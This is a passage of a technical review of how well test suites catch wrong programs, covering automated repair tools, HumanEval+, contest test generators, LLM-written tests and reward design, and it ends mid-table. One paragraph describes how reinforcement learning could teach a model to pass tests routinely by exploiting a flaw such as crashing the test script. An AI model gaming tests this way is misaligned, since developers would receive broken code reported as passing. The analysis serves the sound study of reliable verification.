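Their collection, IntroClass, contains 998 faulty programs that students wrote for six beginners' exercises in C, such as finding the median of three numbers. The instructor's own solutions are only 13 to 24 lines long. Each exercise has two suites:

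- The instructor wrote 6 to 9 tests from the description of the exercise.
- KLEE, a tool that analyses a program's possible paths, generated most of a second suite of 6 to 10 tests. This suite has full branch coverage of the instructor's solution.

The researchers ran GenProg and RSRepair (also called TrpAutoRepair) on the 778 programs that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. They gave the tools a quarter, half, three quarters or all of those tests, and ran each combination 20 times. GenProg found a patch for 60% of the programs and RSRepair for 57%.

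By construction, every patch passed all the tests its tool received, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the generated tests. RSRepair's patches were more likely to break working behaviour when the original program already passed most of its tests.

Patches made with a larger share of the instructor's tests did better on the generated tests, though the relation was weak but statistically significant. Smith and colleagues call this share "coverage", but it measures tests rather than code, so the result concerns suite size more than branch coverage.

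The origin of the tests made a larger difference. When the researchers swapped the suites, using the generated tests for repair and the instructor's for evaluation, the patches did much worse. A suite with full branch coverage of a correct solution was therefore a poor target for the search. However, some of the difference may be due to the change in evaluation suite, since the instructor's tests may be harder to pass.

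Removing unnecessary edits from a patch did not reduce overfitting, and combining several patches for the same bug reduced it only slightly. The students overfitted as well, and neither tool did significantly better than they did.

### Whether the metrics predict regressions

These studies show that search finds gaps in test suites, but not whether a developer could have used a metric to detect them in advance. Tan (2017) tested this directly in an experiment reported in *Design of Repair Operators for Automated Program Repair*. Jooyong Yi, Tan and three colleagues also published the experiment as a journal article in 2018.

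The researchers used 142 faulty versions of ten C programs, ranging from tcas, with 173 lines, to PHP, with over a million. They drew 14,600 random suites from the programs' existing tests. Most suites had between 1 and 100 tests, and every suite had at least one test that failed. GenProg then had an hour to find a patch for each suite, and succeeded 3,818 times.

To evaluate a patch, the researchers ran all the program's available tests, including those outside the suite. They counted a regression if the patched program failed any test that the faulty program had passed. Of the patches, 1,545 (40%) caused regressions. PHP accounts for much of this, and without it the figure is 29%.

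The 40% is the share of accepted patches that introduced regressions, not the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong patches that were accepted. It is a lower bound on the share of accepted patches that are wrong, because a patch that only partly fixes the original bug does not count as a regression.

For each program, the researchers correlated the regression ratio with several properties of the suites. A negative correlation means that suites with higher values led to fewer regressions:

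| Program | Patches | With regressions | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Number of tests | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tcas | 972 | 36% | −0.92 | −0.84 | −0.87 | −0.93 |
| tot_info | 137 | 12% | −0.89 | −0.88 | −0.84 | −0.86 |
| print_tokens | 28 | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| print_tokens2 | 235 | 4% | −1.00* | 0.65 | −0.88 | −0.80 |
| schedule | 37 | 100% | – | – | – | – |
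| schedule2 | 108 | 49% | −0.40 | 0.12* | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| PHP | 1,666 | 55% | −0.65 | −0.75 | −0.88 | −0.06 |
| libtiff | 313 | 13% | −0.70 | −0.73 | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| grep | 128 | 32% | −0.92 | −0.85 | −0.62 | −0.51 |
| findutils | 194 | 43% | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.86 | −0.78 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Most of the correlations are strongly negative. Statement coverage is the only metric with a negative correlation for all eight programs, and Tan concludes that raising it is the most promising way to reduce regressions. The mutation score has the weakest correlation for all four large programs, and for schedule2 its correlation is strongly positive, the opposite of the desired result.

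### How strong these correlations really are

The correlations look much stronger than those in the dispute over suite size, but they measure something different, because the regression ratio is cumulative. At a mutation score of 0.5, for example, it is the share of regressions among all patches from suites with scores of *up to* 0.5. Each value therefore includes every patch counted at lower scores, which smooths out most of the variation between suites.

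Suppose, for example, that there are 100 patches at each of ten evenly spaced mutation scores. At the lowest score, 60 of them cause regressions, and at each of the other nine, 40 do, so above the lowest score a higher score makes no difference. The cumulative ratio still falls at every step, from 60% to 50%, 47%, 45% and finally 42%, because each new group dilutes the first one. The correlation between the score and the cumulative ratio is −0.81, while the correlation between the score and regressions across the 1,000 individual patches is −0.06. The usual significance tests also overstate the significance of the first correlation, because they assume independent data points, which cumulative ratios are not.

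The direction of the effect is still informative, and for tcas the cumulative figures can be separated by range of mutation score. Suites with scores up to 0.55 led to 97 patches, of which 62 (64%) caused regressions. Suites with scores above 0.55 and up to 0.79 led to 873 more, of which 285 (33%) caused regressions, which is a useful improvement but still a large share.

The metrics are much less useful for predicting how many patches will be wrong. The suites that produced patches for print_tokens averaged 88% statement coverage and a mutation score of 0.82, and none of those patches caused a regression. The suites that produced patches for schedule averaged slightly higher, at 97% and 0.84, but all of their patches caused regressions. These samples are small, but they show that a score can't be converted to a fixed regression rate.

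The researchers also let suite size vary, which complicates the comparison. On the four large programs (the last four in the table), statement coverage, branch coverage and the number of tests each had an average correlation of about −0.8. With rank correlations instead, statement coverage and the number of tests tied for first place across all eight programs. A separate analysis that adjusted for size still found a significant effect of statement coverage for every program except PHP, where it narrowly missed significance. Coverage therefore seems to add some information beyond suite size, but probably less than the table suggests.

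Some of the data behind the ranking of the metrics is also weak. The correlation of −1.00 for print_tokens2 comes from suites whose statement coverage ranged only from 7% to 8%. The surprising correlation of 0.83 for schedule2 comes from mutation scores between 0.67 and 0.73.

The mutation score had a particular disadvantage on the large programs, where the researchers could run only 1% to 3% of the mutants. Tan suggests that it also did poorly because GenProg edits only suspicious places, whereas the mutants came from all over the files under repair, so killing most of them was irrelevant to the patches GenProg might try. This resembles the problem of irrelevant mutants that Papadakis and colleagues found. A developer could reduce it by making mutants only in the code a search is likely to change.

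The researchers also tried a new metric, the share of tests in a suite that kill at least one mutant. On the large programs, its correlations with regressions were between −0.47 and −0.82, stronger than those of the mutation score, but on three of the four small programs the correlation had the wrong sign.

GenProg usually found patches more often with higher-scoring test suites on the small programs, and less often on the large ones. This may be because more tests help to locate a fault but also leave fewer patches that pass them all.

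### Other repair methods and stronger searches

Some repair tools derive logical constraints from the tests and solve them to obtain a patch. Le, Thung and colleagues, in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, studied such tools on IntroClass and on Codeflaws, a collection of faulty programs from programming contests. They found that these tools overfit too, so GenProg's crude edits are not the only cause of overfitting. Yi, Tan and colleagues repeated their own experiment with one of these tools, SemFix, on four programs. Statement coverage and suite size again correlated negatively with regressions in all four, though not all the correlations were significant.

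The evidence on coverage is less favourable for real Java bugs. Four repair tools, including GenProg, each found patches for 10.6% to 19.0% of the bugs, and only 13.8% to 46.1% of those patches passed an independent set of tests. Larger suites led to very slightly better patches, but suites with higher coverage tended to lead to worse ones.

Generating more tests helps with only one kind of overfitting. Suppose a tool generates tests for the faulty shipping function, which gives free delivery only above 50, and uses that function's outputs as the expected values. The test f(20) = 5 is correct and blocks the patch that makes all deliveries free. But at 50, the faulty function wrongly returns 5, so a generated test either enforces the bug or has to be discarded. In experiments on 224 Defects4J bugs, generated tests effectively prevented patches from breaking working behaviour, but did little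 to prevent patches that repaired a bug only partly.

Language models are much stronger searchers than any of these tools, but their wrong patches also pass tests, for instance on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. As with the older tools, any search that stops when the tests pass can stop at a wrong program. The older numbers don't apply to language models, though, because they depend on how many candidates are correct. A model can write new code, so far more of its candidates are correct. Suppose a suite accepts every correct candidate and one wrong candidate in 1,000. If one candidate in 100,000 is correct, about 99% of the accepted patches are wrong. If 20% of candidates are correct, that falls to about 0.4%.

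The false acceptance rate may change, however. GenProg's typical wrong patch deletes a feature, and almost any test that uses the feature and checks the result will fail. This may be why statement coverage was a comparatively good predictor. A stronger model is more likely to keep the feature but get an unusual case wrong. The compiler bugs that Csmith found were like this, and many of them may have been in code that existing tests already ran. For such mistakes, coverage would be a worse predictor than it was for GenProg, and mutants that imitate small mistakes might be a better one. Experiments on GenProg can't settle this, because it rarely produced wrong patches of that kind.

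GenProg also starts afresh with each bug, so finding a patch that passed by crashing PHP's test script did not make it more likely to produce a similar patch for the next bug. Reinforcement learning would reward such a patch and make similar ones more frequent, so a model could come to pass tests routinely by exploiting a flaw that GenProg found by accident.

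## Short programming problems: measuring a suite with known wrong solutions

The most direct way to estimate how many of a language model's wrong programs a suite would accept is to run the suite on programs already known to be right or wrong. We can learn little about this from GenProg's patches. If the suite accepts 12 of 100 wrong programs and rejects 5 of 100 correct ones, its estimated false acceptance rate is 12% and its estimated false rejection rate is 5%. Mutation testing also runs a suite on wrong programs, but it generates them artificially, whereas people or models wrote these programs while trying to solve the problem.

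The labels "right" and "wrong" must come from something more reliable than the suite being measured, such as a far larger set of tests or the official judge of a programming contest. Short programming problems suit this method because their solutions run quickly and people and models have attempted the problems many times.

### HumanEval and its extended tests

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, each with a description, a reference solution and, on average, 9.6 tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, showed how much these tests missed. One task is to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. On the original test inputs the elements happened to come out sorted, so the program passed.

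Liu and colleagues built a tool, EvalPlus, that adds tests in three steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, and writes about 30 new inputs meant to be difficult.
2. The tool makes about 1,000 more by changing these at random according to their type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1, for example, or removes or repeats an item in a list.
3. It runs the reference solution on every input to get the expected output.

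The second step is often called mutation, but it is unrelated to mutation testing because it changes the inputs, not the program. The third step is differential testing, which depends on a correct reference solution, and the reference was wrong in 18 of the 164 tasks. One reference solution for checking dates rejected 31 December because its author had left out a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests exposed the error. The researchers rewrote all the reference solutions. For 83 tasks they also wrote conditions that an input must meet, so that no program would fail on an input the task does not allow.

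The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per task on average. The researchers tried it on 26 models, and nearly all the pass rates fell. The table shows five models that each wrote one program per task. The last column treats a program as wrong if it fails HumanEval+:

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed HumanEval+ | Wrong programs that the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
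| GPT-4 | 145 (88.4%) | 125 (76.2%) | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| ChatGPT | 120 (73.2%) | 104 (63.4%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| CodeLlama-34B | 85 (51.8%) | 70 (42.7%) | 15 of 94 (16%) |
| StarCoder | 56 (34.1%) | 48 (29.3%) | 8 of 116 (7%) |
| CodeGen-2B | 40 (24.4%) | 34 (20.7%) | 6 of 130 (5%) |

The same tests accepted half of GPT-4's wrong programs and a twentieth of CodeGen-2B's. This fits the earlier suspicion that a stronger model's mistakes show up only on unusual inputs. But the share of accepted programs that were wrong was similar for all five models, between 13% and 18%, because the stronger models also wrote fewer wrong programs.

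The extra tests also changed some rankings. Phind-CodeLlama scored below ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3% against 73.2%) but above it on HumanEval+ (67.1% against 63.4%).

MBPP is a larger collection of simple Python tasks, with only three tests each. Its extended version, MBPP+, adds tests and also lowers scores. In *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 79.2% with the original MBPP tests and 68.0% with the added ones.

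### Choosing tests by branches, mutants or wrong programs

Running hundreds of tests on every program is slow, so Liu and colleagues looked for a small subset that would do nearly as well. They kept the original tests and added as few of the new ones as possible, using three different criteria:

- **Branches.** The subset must cover every branch that the full suite covers.
- **Mutants.** It must kill every mutant of the reference solution that the full suite kills.
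- **Wrong programs.** It must reject every wrong program by other models that the full suite rejects. When they evaluated GPT-4, for example, they left out GPT-4's own programs when choosing the tests.

This compares coverage and mutation testing on errors that language models really made. The researchers report pass rates for 19 models, which convert to numbers of programs because each model wrote one program for each of the 164 tasks. The original tests accepted 105 programs that the full suite rejected. The smaller suites caught this many of them:

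| Criterion | Tests per task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 17 other models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 11.3 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 19 (18%) |
| Mutants | 11.4 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 26 (25%) |
| Wrong programs | about 14 | 16 | 13 | 66 | 95 (90%) |
| All three together | about 16 | 17 | 13 | 66 | 96 (91%) |
| Full suite | about 775 | 20 | 16 | 69 | 105 |

The suites chosen to match the full suite's mutation score missed three quarters of the errors that the full suite caught, and those chosen to match its branch coverage missed even more. A developer who added tests until either metric stopped rising would have added fewer than two tests per task, because the original tests already covered most branches and killed most mutants of these short reference solutions.

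The suites selected using wrong programs were larger, with about four added tests per task, which may explain part of their advantage. Size does not seem to explain all of it, because each added test caught about twice as many wrong programs as a test selected using branches or mutants, even though later tests usually contribute less than earlier ones. The results do not include a comparison with random suites of 14 tests, which would have settled the question.

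The mutant criterion caught 15 of the 36 wrong programs from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the two strongest models, while the branch criterion caught 7. The two criteria did about equally well on the other models. This fits the idea that mutants resemble the small mistakes a capable programmer makes, but the numbers are small, and several of the programs probably contain the same mistake.

The high score for wrong programs depends on different models making similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that they often do. Some of the 19 models are different sizes of the same model, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Still, programs from other models, nearly all of them weaker than GPT-4, were enough to catch 16 of its 20 undetected errors, which is encouraging.

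On contest problems, which are harder, Ye and colleagues also tried choosing a small suite by coverage and other standard criteria. They report that these "proved ineffective", but give no figures. They instead chose tests that rejected wrong solutions written by models of several sizes, prompted to imitate programmers of different skill. This cut the suites to about 20 tests, a fifth of their original size, and lowered the share of wrong solutions detected only from 95.6% to 94.7%. However, they generated the wrong solutions for this evaluation the same way as those used to choose the tests, so the loss could be larger on a new model's programs.

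### Contest problems and CodeContests+

Programming contests provide far more labelled programs. Their websites judge every submission and often publish the verdict, though they usually keep the tests secret. Anyone training a model on the problems must therefore make new tests, and can check them against submissions with official verdicts.

DeepMind released one such collection, CodeContests, in 2022 with its code-writing system AlphaCode. It made most of the tests by randomly changing existing inputs, such as by raising a number by 1 or swapping two characters. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites two figures from this period. Of the programs that passed the tests in APPS, an earlier collection, 60% were wrong. Of those that passed the tests in CodeContests, 46% would have failed tests written by people, mainly because they were too slow. Both figures are percentages of accepted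 programs, so they depend on the model that wrote the programs as well as on the tests.

Random changes to a test input can also break the rules of a problem. Suppose the task is to order jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on. If a random change makes two jobs depend on each other, no valid order exists, and a correct program may fail. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% obeyed the rules.

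To replace them, a language model agent reads each problem and writes a generator, a program that produces inputs of various sizes and kinds, including cases meant to catch likely mistakes. A second agent writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input meets all the problem's rules. If an input fails, the validator's error message goes back to the first agent, which corrects the generator. A known correct solution then produces the expected outputs. For problems with several right answers, a third program checks whether an answer is acceptable.

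Wang and colleagues tested the old and new suites on 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. This took more than 300 million program runs. For each problem, they calculated the share of correct submissions each suite accepted and the share of incorrect ones it rejected.

For more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the incorrect submissions but also at least 90% of the correct ones. A low false acceptance rate means little without the false rejection rate, because a suite that rejects every program has a false acceptance rate of zero. New suites averaging 98 tests per problem, slightly fewer than the old ones, kept both error rates acceptably low for nearly twice as many problems. Even the smallest version of the new suites, with 25 tests per problem, did so for over 80% more problems than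 the old suites.

### HardTestGen and slow programs

A contest program must also finish within a time limit, which creates a kind of error that coverage cannot detect. He et al. give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks the whole path for each node, so its running time grows with the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. It passes on random trees, which are shallow, but runs out of time on a tree that is one long chain. The program executes the same statements in both cases, so a suite without the chain can have full branch coverage. Ordinary mutants are unlikely to reveal the missing test either, because small changes to a fast algorithm rarely produce a naive one.

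HardTestGen, the method that He and colleagues developed, uses four kinds of input:

- A language model writes 10 small inputs directly.
- The model writes a program that draws random inputs within the allowed ranges.
- If the answers fall into a few categories, such as yes and no, the model instead writes a separate generator for each category, so that the tests include all of them.
- The model describes several flawed solutions, works out where each would fail or be too slow, and writes generators for those cases. He and colleagues call these hacking inputs.

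Like mutation testing, the last kind starts from imagined wrong programs, but their flaws are in the choice of algorithm. To get expected outputs, the researchers run up to eight human solutions and keep the tests if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

They evaluated the tests on 1,253 problems. Three models wrote ten programs for each problem, and the labels came from official tests or from submitting the programs to the contest site. The table gives the share of accepted programs that were wrong, averaged over difficulty levels, with the hardest level in brackets:

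| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 48% (89%) | 38% (76%) | 15% (42%) |
| TACO, another collection | 39% (82%) | 30% (66%) | 12% (37%) |
| HardTestGen, directly written inputs only | 58% (92%) | 47% (83%) | 19% (53%) |
| HardTestGen, without hacking inputs | 35% (52%) | 27% (41%) | 9% (23%) |
| HardTestGen, all inputs | 21% (44%) | 18% (40%) | 7% (18%) |

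The full tests also accepted 92% to 96% of the correct programs, while TACO's accepted 75% to 79%. The hacking inputs helped the smallest model's results most, probably because weaker programmers more often write correct but slow programs. Exceeding the time limit accounted for 30% of the models' wrong programs and 15% of the human ones.

Even with the best tests, 44% of the smallest model's accepted programs for the hardest problems were wrong. If only 1% of the model's programs for these problems were correct, accepting about 0.8% of the wrong ones would be enough to produce that figure.

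### When stronger tests reject correct programs

The added tests in HardTestGen cost almost no correct programs, but that is not always so. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, wanted to train models to write faster programs and first had to strengthen the tests in CodeContests. A model wrote input generators, and the researchers kept the resulting tests if at least two human solutions agreed on every output. They then checked the tests on a random sample of problems, of which 257 received new tests:

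| Average over 257 problems | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect submissions accepted | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Correct submissions accepted | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The figure of 99.99% is no credit to the original tests, because the researchers had already discarded any "correct" submission that failed them. Some of the submissions that the new tests reject may therefore have been wrong all along. A rejection can mean that the label is wrong, that the new test breaks the rules, or that the problem has several right answers. Chambon and colleagues inspected some problems by hand and found different explanations:

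| Problem | Incorrect accepted | Correct accepted | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.91% → 0% | 100% → 98.28% | The three rejected "correct" programs had bugs |
| 20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.67% | The rejected programs had genuine bugs |
| 77 | 20.28% → 3.00% | 100% → 80.52% | A hard problem with subtleties that the old tests missed |
| 97 | 27.59% → 0% | 100% → 48.00% | An added input broke the rules |
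| 67 | 5.26% → 0% | 100% → 11.76% | The added inputs were too large for most correct programs |

Problem 77 shows the trade-off. The added tests removed most of the false acceptances, but they also rejected 30 of 154 submissions labelled correct. Suppose for a moment that those labels are right. The added tests then correct the verdict on 17.28% of wrong programs and spoil it on 19.48% of correct ones. If a share p of a model's programs is correct, the tests make more verdicts right than wrong only when

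(1 − p) × 17.28% > p × 19.48%,

which holds when p is below about 47%. If the model solves the problem 20% of the time, the share of wrong verdicts falls from 16% to 6%. If it solves the problem 90% of the time, the share rises from 2% to 18%. The same tests could therefore improve the reward early in training and make it less accurate later. If the 30 rejected programs were in fact wrong, the trade-off disappears, and this is why the labels matter so much.

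The researchers settled such cases with fixed limits. They removed any added test that too many correct submissions failed or timed out on, up to a maximum share of the suite. They then dropped any problem whose tests still rejected more than 25% of the correct submissions or accepted more than 5% of the incorrect ones. They kept Problem 77, which stayed within both limits, because dropping every such case would have left mostly easy problems. This stage cut the collection from 3,928 problems to 3,061.

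### Why repeated sampling reaches a ceiling

A model can use a test suite to keep trying until one of its programs passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) that this cannot raise accuracy indefinitely unless the tests are perfect. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. In the first section's example, the tests accept 10% of wrong programs. On easy problems, where 80% of attempts are correct, about 98% of passing programs are correct. On hard problems, where 2% of attempts are correct, only 17% of passing programs are. If a benchmark has equal numbers of both, the model scores 41% with one attempt per problem and at most about 57% with unlimited attempts. A stronger model that solves 60% at the first attempt stays ahead, however many attempts the weaker one makes.

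### Training with better and worse tests

Four of these teams also trained models by reinforcement learning, once with earlier tests and once with their own. All four then used LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt. The teams used different parts of the benchmark, so scores are comparable only within a row:

| Study | Model | Before training | Earlier tests | New tests |
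|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest* | Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 18.7 | 20.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, medium problems | Qwen2.5-32B | – | 78.6 | 81.2 |

The new tests gave better results in every row, by between 1 and 3 percentage points. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the model was slightly worse after training with TACO's tests than before training. The difference between the two sets of tests was larger when the model had ten attempts at each of the 105 problems, of which it solved 65% after training with the new tests and 57% after training with TACO's.

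These comparisons agree, but each has a weakness. He et al. compared only one training run per set of tests. They also fine-tuned the same model on about 5,000 of its own solutions, chosen in three ways. Training on solutions that had failed the tests gave a better single-attempt score (34.0%) than training on solutions chosen at random (32.8%), which suggests differences of a point or so may be noise. Fu et al. selected the 3,000 training problems separately for each set of tests, so the problems differed as well as the tests.

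None of the four experiments shows that fewer false acceptances caused the gain, because the new tests generally made fewer false rejections too. In CodeContests, where the tests for thousands of problems had rejected nearly every correct program, false rejections may have been the larger problem. Separating their effects requires an experiment that changes only one type of error, such as the controlled MBPP experiment described later.

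Ye and colleagues show that false acceptances can hurt training, in their experiment mainly by leaving the model little to learn from. They trained a model on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a collection of artificial problems with weak tests. Their training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Nearly all the attempts soon passed, so there was almost nothing to reinforce, and the model's average score over several benchmarks fell from 57.2 to 56.7. Removing problems that were too easy or had too few tests raised the score to 57.7, and giving the remaining problems better tests raised it to 58.8.

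### Whose wrong programs to use

An error rate measured on one source of programs may not apply to another. The HumanEval results showed this for models of 2023, and Fu and colleagues found the same pattern with later ones. They ran three sets of tests on contest solutions from three DeepSeek models, listed here from weakest to strongest. The figures are the shares of wrong programs accepted:

| Tests | Distilled 7B model | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
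|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 35% | 52% | 71% |
| Generated tests in CodeContests | 11% | 15% | 21% |
| Klear-CodeTest | 9% | 12% | 16% |

The labels make the exact figures doubtful. Fu and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all three sets of tests, so wrong programs that passed everything were counted as correct, which makes the rates too low. By this definition no set of tests could reject a correct program, yet the paper reports that the sets rejected between 7% and 32% of correct programs, so its description of the method must be incomplete or mistaken. The direction of the results still agrees with HumanEval, and the stronger model's errors were harder to detect with every set of tests.

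The source of the programs can change which suite looks better. On programs from all three models that He and colleagues tested, HardTestGen's tests let through a smaller share of wrong programs than TACO's. On human submissions to 800 problems, HardTestGen's tests did slightly worse, with 21% of the programs they accepted being wrong, against 18.5% for TACO's, although they still rejected far fewer correct programs. The two comparisons used different problems, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, the 1.72 million human submissions behind CodeContests+ may be a poor guide to programs from a model that makes different mistakes.

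The number of wrong programs also limits what can be learned about a single problem. If a suite rejects all 100 wrong programs drawn at random from some source, the 3/n rule from differential testing gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on its false acceptance rate for that source. That bound is still too high for problems that the model rarely solves. Pooling many problems gives a more precise average but can hide a few whose tests accept almost anything.

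Finally, because the false acceptance rate can rise during training, a developer would have to periodically collect new wrong programs from the model and label them with a stronger check than the training tests. He et al. were able to label programs by submitting them to the contest sites, but found this far too slow to use as the reward itself.

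## Test suites written by language models

The teams in the previous section had collections of programs already known to be right or wrong. Most code has no such collection, so people who evaluate tests written by language models usually rely on coverage. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen list 16 earlier evaluations. Five of them reported mutation scores, and four checked whether the tests found real bugs.

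### Eleven models and 318 Java bugs

Zhao and colleagues measured coverage, mutation scores and detection of real bugs for the same tests. They used 11 models from six developers, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 13 settings. They took 318 methods from Defects4J, each with a faulty and a repaired version. In every setting, the model wrote one suite from each version of each method, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests, or about 12 tests per suite.

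A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one. The researchers then correlated coverage and mutation scores with the share of bugs detected, in three ways:

- **Across models.** They averaged the results of each setting over all its suites, which gives 13 data points.
- **Within one model.** They drew 1,000 random sets of 100 methods and averaged one model's results over each set.
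- **Combined.** They pooled the random sets from all the models.

The correlations with bugs detected are given below for suites written from the repaired code. "Breadth" is the share of all mutants that a suite kills, and "depth" is the share it kills among the mutants it runs. Both scores come from Inozemtseva and Holmes.

| | Across models | Combined | Within one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.37 | mostly below 0.2 |
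| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.39 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.57 | 0.38 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Mutation score (breadth) | 0.86 | 0.48 | below 0.4 |
| Mutation score (depth) | 0.49 | 0.51 | below 0.4 |

Across models, branch coverage and the mutation score did equally well, partly because they correlated with each other (0.82). A developer choosing a model to write tests could therefore use branch coverage, which takes much less computation.

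Correlations within one model compare its suites for different methods, and they are weak. If a model's tests cover 95% of one method's branches and 80% of another's, the difference is little help in predicting which method's bug they will catch. Averaging over random sets of methods should leave the correlation about as strong as it is for single methods. Averaging each model's results over all the methods cancels most of the differences between methods and leaves the differences between models. The weak correlations within a model are the ones that matter to a developer who wants to discard the poorest of many generated suites.

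The result across models also rests on only 13 points, so the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.59 to 0.96. Even that is optimistic, because two models supply two points each and branch coverage was the best of three coverage measures. The correlations also fell when the researchers pooled all branches or mutants, which gave long methods more weight. The correlation for branch coverage dropped to 0.54 and was no longer significant, while the one for the mutation score dropped to 0.62.

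### Why the number of tests mattered little

Suite size explained little of the correlation in Zhao and colleagues' study, although it explained much of it in the studies they set out to replicate. The number of tests correlated with the mutation score at only 0.03 in the combined view and 0.19 across models. They also cut every suite to 3, 5 or 10 randomly chosen tests. Across models, the correlations with bugs detected at those sizes were 0.68, 0.86 and 0.86 for branch coverage, and 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83 for the mutation score.

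The likely reason is that the older studies drew tests at random from a pool for a whole project, so each additional test tended to reach new code, while a language model writes each suite for one method. It probably writes more tests when the method has more behaviour to check, so 5 tests for a simple method may be as thorough as 15 for a complicated one. This does not show that adding tests to a given suite is useless, because the suites of different sizes were written for different methods.

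### When coverage reaches its ceiling

*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (September 2026) examined 4,000 test suites generated for 100 Python classes with ten model settings and four prompts. Among the suites that ran, median line and branch coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt, so median coverage could not distinguish between the models. Average mutation scores ranged from 84% to 96%. The mutation score had a correlation of 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage.

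These correlations are low partly because most suites reach the same coverage ceiling, so coverage can't account for the differences between their mutation scores. The study included no real bugs, so it does not show whether the suites with higher mutation scores were better at finding them.

The averages also leave out suites that did not run. DeepSeek Chat had the highest average mutation score, 94.6%, but only 18% of its suites ran. GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning averaged 90.7%, and 78% of its suites ran. If DeepSeek Chat's suites ran mainly for the easier classes, its higher score may be due more to the classes than to the tests.

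### Tests that record a bug as intended behaviour

The correlations of 0.86 apply to tests written from correct code. Such tests can catch mistakes introduced later, but developers also want tests that reveal mistakes already in the code. When models wrote tests from the faulty versions, Zhao and colleagues found only weak correlations between coverage and bugs detected, even across models.

One of their examples is StringUtils.equals, a Java method that compares two pieces of text. Java can store text in several types of object, including String and StringBuilder, and the method should return "true" whenever the contents match. The faulty version uses String's own comparison, which returns "false" for anything that is not a String, so it treats "abc" in a String and "abc" in a StringBuilder as different.

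A model given the repaired code wrote a test asserting that the two are equal. When given the faulty code with the same prompt, it wrote a test that calls the method with the same values but asserts that the two are *not* equal. The second test passes on the faulty code and fails on the repaired code, so a verifier that included it would accept programs with this bug and reject correct ones.

Mutation analysis does not catch the mistaken test, because it requires every test to pass on the original program. A test that exposes the bug fails on the faulty code, so the tester would have to remove it before making any mutants. The mistaken test would stay and could raise the score by killing mutants, including one that made the faulty comparison always return "true" and one that happened to repair the bug.

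Some tests calculate the expected value when they run, instead of containing a wrong value that was copied in. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* examines such tests in an air traffic control simulator. One test checked the width of the racetrack-shaped path that an aircraft flies while waiting to land, with a tolerance of 6%. A mutant made the path 24% narrower, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the same mutated code. When the expected values came from published flight procedures instead, the tests killed 8 more of 46 mutants.

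Mutation testing can reveal when a test computes its expected value from the code under test, because mutants that the test should catch survive, but it cannot reveal a fixed expected value that was wrong from the start. When developers have a model generate tests from a reference solution, the model could therefore copy mistakes like those in HumanEval's reference solutions, even if the tests have high coverage and mutation scores.

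### Coverage as a reward

Asking a model for better tests has a limited effect. In the Python study, models were prompted in one condition for tests that would fail if an operator or constant changed. This prompt gave the highest mutation score in seven of the ten settings, but for most models the choice of prompt changed the average score by less than four points. Several teams have instead used reinforcement learning to train models to write tests, with coverage or killed mutants as part of the reward.

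Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, rewarded branch coverage. A test that crashes earns −2, and one that fails on a correct solution earns between −2 and −1. If the test passes and covers a share c of the branches, it earns

r = (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1),

where α sets how steeply the reward rises. With α = 3, for example, 50% coverage earns 0.18, 90% earns 0.73 and 100% earns 1, so the last few branches are worth the most. The researchers multiply this by up to 2 for complicated functions.

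The first section's two shipping tests would get the maximum score under this formula even without their assertions, although they would then kill none of the eight mutants.

To find out how useful the trained model's tests were, Shi and colleagues had other models write several programs for each problem and chose the one that passed the most tests. These are the results on HumanEval+ with programs by Llama 3 8B:

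| Source of the tests | Tests that pass on a correct solution | Branch coverage | Problems with a correct program chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no tests | – | – | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, before training | 34.5% | 73.2% | 55.8% |
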